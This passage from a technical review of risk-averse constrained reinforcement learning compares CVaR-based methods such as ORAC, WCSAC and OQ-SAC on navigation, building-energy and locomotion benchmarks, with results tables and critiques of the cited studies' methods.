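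Episode costs would not help much here either. Episode-cost CVaR stays at 20 as long as the agent meets the guard in at least 5% of episodes. With a 10% chance of a guard, an agent that always takes the short route would have to switch to the long one in more than half of its episodes before its CVaR fell.

Training can miss a good policy even when every cost estimate is exact. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give an example in *SB-TRPO* with a cost budget of zero. All the reward is in a second state, where one of the actions incurs a cost. The best policy enters that state and takes the other action. CPO reduces cost as fast as it can until it meets the budget, partly by making the agent enter that state less often. It never reverses this, so an agent that starts by entering half the time can never earn more than half the available reward. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update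 to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves the agent room to learn the right action in the second state. They prove that the exact version of this update finds the best zero-cost policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

### Exploring with optimistic estimates

The algorithm of McCarthy and colleagues, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), adds deliberate exploration to WCSAC. It trains two reward critics and several quantile cost critics, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that an action needs more data. For reward it takes an upper bound, and for each quantile of cost a lower one:

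$$\hat Q^r = \mu_r + \beta_r\,\sigma_r, \qquad \hat q_\tau = \mu_\tau - \beta_c\,\sigma_\tau$$

The means μ and standard deviations σ are across critics, and β_r and β_c set the degree of optimism. The average of the lowered quantiles in the tail gives an optimistic CVaR, $\hat\Gamma_\alpha$. While collecting data, the agent shifts its average action from μ_T to

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\|g\|_{\Sigma_T}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\big[\hat Q^r - \hat\lambda\,\hat\Gamma_\alpha\big]$$

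where Σ_T is the variance of the policy's actions and δ limits the shift. The weight λ̂ is the usual multiplier plus the amount by which $\hat\Gamma_\alpha$ exceeds the budget, or minus the amount by which it falls short, and never below zero. The actor itself still trains on the ordinary estimates.

Suppose two critics estimate the tail cost of the long route as 4 and 10. Their average, 7, is over the budget of 5. With β_c = 2, the lower bound is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the agent tries the route and learns its true cost. This optimism can't correct an error that all the critics share, because the bound then equals the average.

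ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with a 15% chance of a guard and in eight of ten with a 10% chance. WCSAC found it in 9 of 20 runs overall, against ORAC's 18, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC converged faster, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs, ORAC was slower in the easier setting (230,000 steps against about 180,000) and faster in the harder one (about 204,000 against 250,000). Both agents received a bonus of one point in the upper right corner of the maze. McCarthy and colleagues added it to encourage exploration of the long route, because agents in early experiments got stuck in that corner.

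The printed formula for CVaR averages the quantiles above α instead of those above 1 − α. At α = 0.05, the result would be close to the mean, so a reimplementation should use the worst 5%.

### ORAC in navigation and a building

The next experiments used versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10, the usual 2.5% of steps. McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times, for five million steps each time, and tested each result for 100 episodes. The number in an agent's name is its α.

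| Agent | PointGoal1: return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 | PointButton1: return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC-0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC-0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC-0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
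| ORAC-0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

ORAC met its own tail limit in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On PointButton1 at α = 0.25, for example, ORAC's return was 11.2 ± 3.1 and WCSAC's was 10.1 ± 3.7.

How the algorithm computes CVaR mattered more than exploration. The WCSAC in this table uses the linear form of CVaR from SRCPO, with a learned threshold and the expected cost above it, instead of averaging upper quantiles directly. In a separate five-run comparison at α = 0.5, replacing the original quantile average with the linear form lowered CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1. It also lowered return by 1.0 and 1.6, respectively.

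The number of cost critics had no consistent effect. On PointButton1 at α = 0.25, ORAC with eight cost critics did best among the agents that met the limit, with a return of 12.7 and a CVaR of 8.2. At α = 0.5, the eight-critic agent exceeded its limit, with a CVaR of 14.1. Most of these variants had only four training runs.

In CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use, the agent keeps a building near its target temperature for a month while drawing little power from the grid. Random power cuts force it to rely on solar power and a battery. The budget is 720, or one degree per hourly step, and α is 0.05.

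| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC and WCSAC both met the tail limit, and ORAC recovered some of the reward that WCSAC gave up. ORAC also broke the temperature limit less often during power cuts, 65% of the time compared with 70% for WCSAC. But for every agent, the average cost in the worst 5% of months was only about 12% higher than in the average month, so a limit of about 645 on the mean would probably have had the same effect as the tail constraint. SAC-Lagrangian failed because it did not meet even the original limit.

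Optimism doesn't always prevent timid behaviour. For their driving tests of COX-Q, Li and colleagues built a version of ORAC with their own pooled critics. When overtaking, it had 100 accidents or serious violations in 2,000 episodes, about the same as COX-Q's 103, but it ran out of time in another 887. COX-Q, which removes conflicts between the reward and cost directions before exploring, never ran out of time. Each method had one training run. In navigation, the two directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps, which helps explain why the choice of exploration rule made little difference there.

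### Mean-cost methods on standard navigation tasks

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming carried out the most direct study of when tails can be controlled. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout and no random actions, and compared CVaR at α = 0.1 with the usual budget of 25. They began with five standard mean-cost methods.

| Task | Method | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR ÷ budget | Mean cost | Return | Runs |
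|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
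| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

No method kept its tail cost within the budget, and only CPO kept its mean cost within it. These results therefore mostly show methods failing to meet the mean constraint. They also depend on the training set-up, since Keswani and colleagues got a mean cost of 20.0 from SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, at a lower return of 15.0.

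### Four kinds of stronger constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to force the tail down in 38 single-seed runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- In 13 runs, a critic predicted the worst future violation. Some versions maximised reward only in states that this critic judged safe, and reduced the predicted violation elsewhere.
- In four runs, the state included the share of the budget still unspent, and a penalty replaced the reward once the budget ran out.
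- In 12 runs, the multiplier followed the tail of recent episode costs, while the actor's penalty still used mean cost.
- In nine runs, a critic with 32 quantiles supplied the actor's penalty, and the multiplier again followed episode costs.

With all four methods, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, but CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Methods that used a multiplier kept a high return only when the multiplier was close to zero.

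The strongly penalised agents did worse than a robot that never moved, which would earn about the same reward at no cost. They had therefore not reached the limit of what the task allows, and something went wrong in training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty can't separate dangerous behaviour from useful behaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation.

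In the table above, SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 had a return of zero and a mean cost of 51, with about 89% of that cost in the worst tenth of episodes. A robot that mostly keeps still, but sometimes comes to rest inside a hazard, would produce this pattern. In that case, the critic would have failed to train the robot to leave the hazard, even though leaving incurs less cost than staying.

The critic's training data may have contributed. In the quantile runs and some of the runs with a tail-driven multiplier, a quarter of each training batch came from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest immediate cost. Tetteh and Fleming describe no correction for this oversampling, which can distort the learned costs if left uncorrected.

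### OQ-SAC

Their main algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with a simplified form of ORAC's exploration. It has three cost critics with 16 quantiles each. The actor's penalty averages the top four, so α is 0.25 in training, while evaluation uses 0.1. The highest of 16 evenly spaced quantile levels is 0.969, so even an exact fit would miss a costly event whose probability is below about 3%.

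OQ-SAC uses a fixed multiplier for each task, so the budget of 25 affects training only through the choice of that multiplier. The method penalizes tail cost but does not increase the multiplier when the tail cost is too high.

Tetteh and Fleming compared OQ-SAC with two mean-cost methods on eight tasks. Most results come from three training runs of a million steps each, but OQ-SAC had five runs on Walker2d and ran for half a million steps on HalfCheetah. An asterisk marks a method that was tail-safe in every run.

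| Task | OQ-SAC: return | CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: return | CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian: return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0* | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0* | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9* | 2,909 | 6.1* | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8* | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
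| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, one run narrowly missed being tail-safe, with a CVaR of 28.3. No method controlled the tail on any navigation task, and none earned much reward there.

The success on Hopper is less impressive than it looks, because the robot probably fell in many episodes, and a fall ends the episode and prevents any further cost. Li and colleagues define the reward for a version of this task as 1 per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. If the same weights apply here, a robot that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000, and one that moved at exactly the speed limit of 0.74 would earn about 1,740. OQ-SAC earned only 877.

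### Neither the tail penalty nor the exploration was necessary

Tetteh and Fleming removed the two main components of OQ-SAC one at a time and trained each version three times. The mean-cost version averages all 16 quantiles instead of the top four. The other version keeps the tail penalty but has no exploratory shift.

| Version | HalfCheetah: return | CVaR | Hopper: return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
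| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Penalty on mean cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| No exploratory shift | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

Every version was tail-safe in every run. On Hopper, both reduced versions earned more than the full algorithm, although the runs varied widely. The HalfCheetah returns aren't directly comparable, because the reduced versions trained for twice as long.

The mean-cost version changes the penalty but keeps the critic, the exploration and the multiplier, so it is close to the control that most studies of tail constraints lack. The tail penalty brought no benefit in this test, but the test could hardly have detected one on HalfCheetah, where costs were zero throughout. Tetteh and Fleming also never removed both components at once or adjusted the multiplier, so a well-chosen fixed penalty may account for most of OQ-SAC's success.

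Lowering the cost limit of an ordinary mean-cost method could also control the tail without giving up the task. In single runs with limits of 25, 10 and 5, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah at 10, with a return of 1,693, and on Hopper at 5, with a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian was tail-safe on Hopper at 5, with a return of 1,319, but was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah at any of the three limits. On Hopper, both methods had higher returns than OQ-SAC at a limit twice the 2.5 that would guarantee a safe tail. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's return was 69% higher than SAC-Lagrangian's.

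They also tested a Gaussian WCSAC with α = 0.1:

| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC CVaR | Tail-safe in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | yes |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | yes |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | no |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | no |

On Ant, WCSAC kept its cost low but did not learn the task. This result is weak evidence about Gaussian critics in general, because the WCSAC in this comparison used a fixed multiplier of 5 on every task. OQ-SAC's multipliers were chosen for each task and ranged from 20 to 30, and the published WCSAC adapts its multiplier during training.

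### Safe episodes that are frequent and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran selected policies for 200 episodes. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, and the median returns of the safe episodes were 2,931 and 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

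This pattern describes success more than it explains it. If ten of 100 test episodes exceed the budget, the worst ten must average more than 25, so a tail-safe policy needs at least 91 safe episodes by definition. If its average return is also high, most of those episodes must be rewarding. Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association and neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition, but having that many safe episodes is necessary. Designers need to know before training begins whether such a policy is achievable, and they can't determine that from the pattern.

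They looked for a cause by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting and OQ-SAC's multiplier fixed at 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

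In the run with two hazards, only six of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177, so keeping most episodes within budget is not enough to control the tail. The agent also failed to learn the task.

Even with one hazard, which can hardly make safe navigation impossible, the policy was not tail-safe. The multiplier of 0.06 was probably too small to make avoiding the hazard worthwhile. The test therefore measures how one fixed penalty performs as the number of hazards grows, not whether a safe policy exists. With eight hazards, safe episodes earned slightly more reward than the average episode. Some of them may have had easier layouts, but there is no sign that safe episodes had to sacrifice reward.

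Two other results suggest that the navigation failures come from training. SafeDreamer achieved near-zero mean cost and high reward on two of the same tasks. On PointGoal1, ORAC at α = 0.25 brought the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the budget, with a return only 7% below SAC-Lagrangian's. Because costs are never negative, the average over the worst tenth can be at most 2.5 times the average over the worst quarter. ORAC's CVaR at 0.1 was therefore at most 2.5 times its budget, compared with at least 4.4 times in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. ORAC had five times as many training steps, more critics and an adaptive multiplier, any of which could explain the difference.

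Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of task type from that of cost structure. The tail was controlled only in locomotion tasks, where cost depends on the robot's own speed, and every failure was in navigation, where cost also depends on a random layout. Most results come from three training runs, and each CVaR estimate from ten episodes. An earlier experiment partly separates task type from cost structure. On StaticEnv, a navigation task with a fixed layout, WCSAC at α = 0.1 was tail-safe with a modest loss of reward. Random layouts may therefore be a greater obstacle than navigation.
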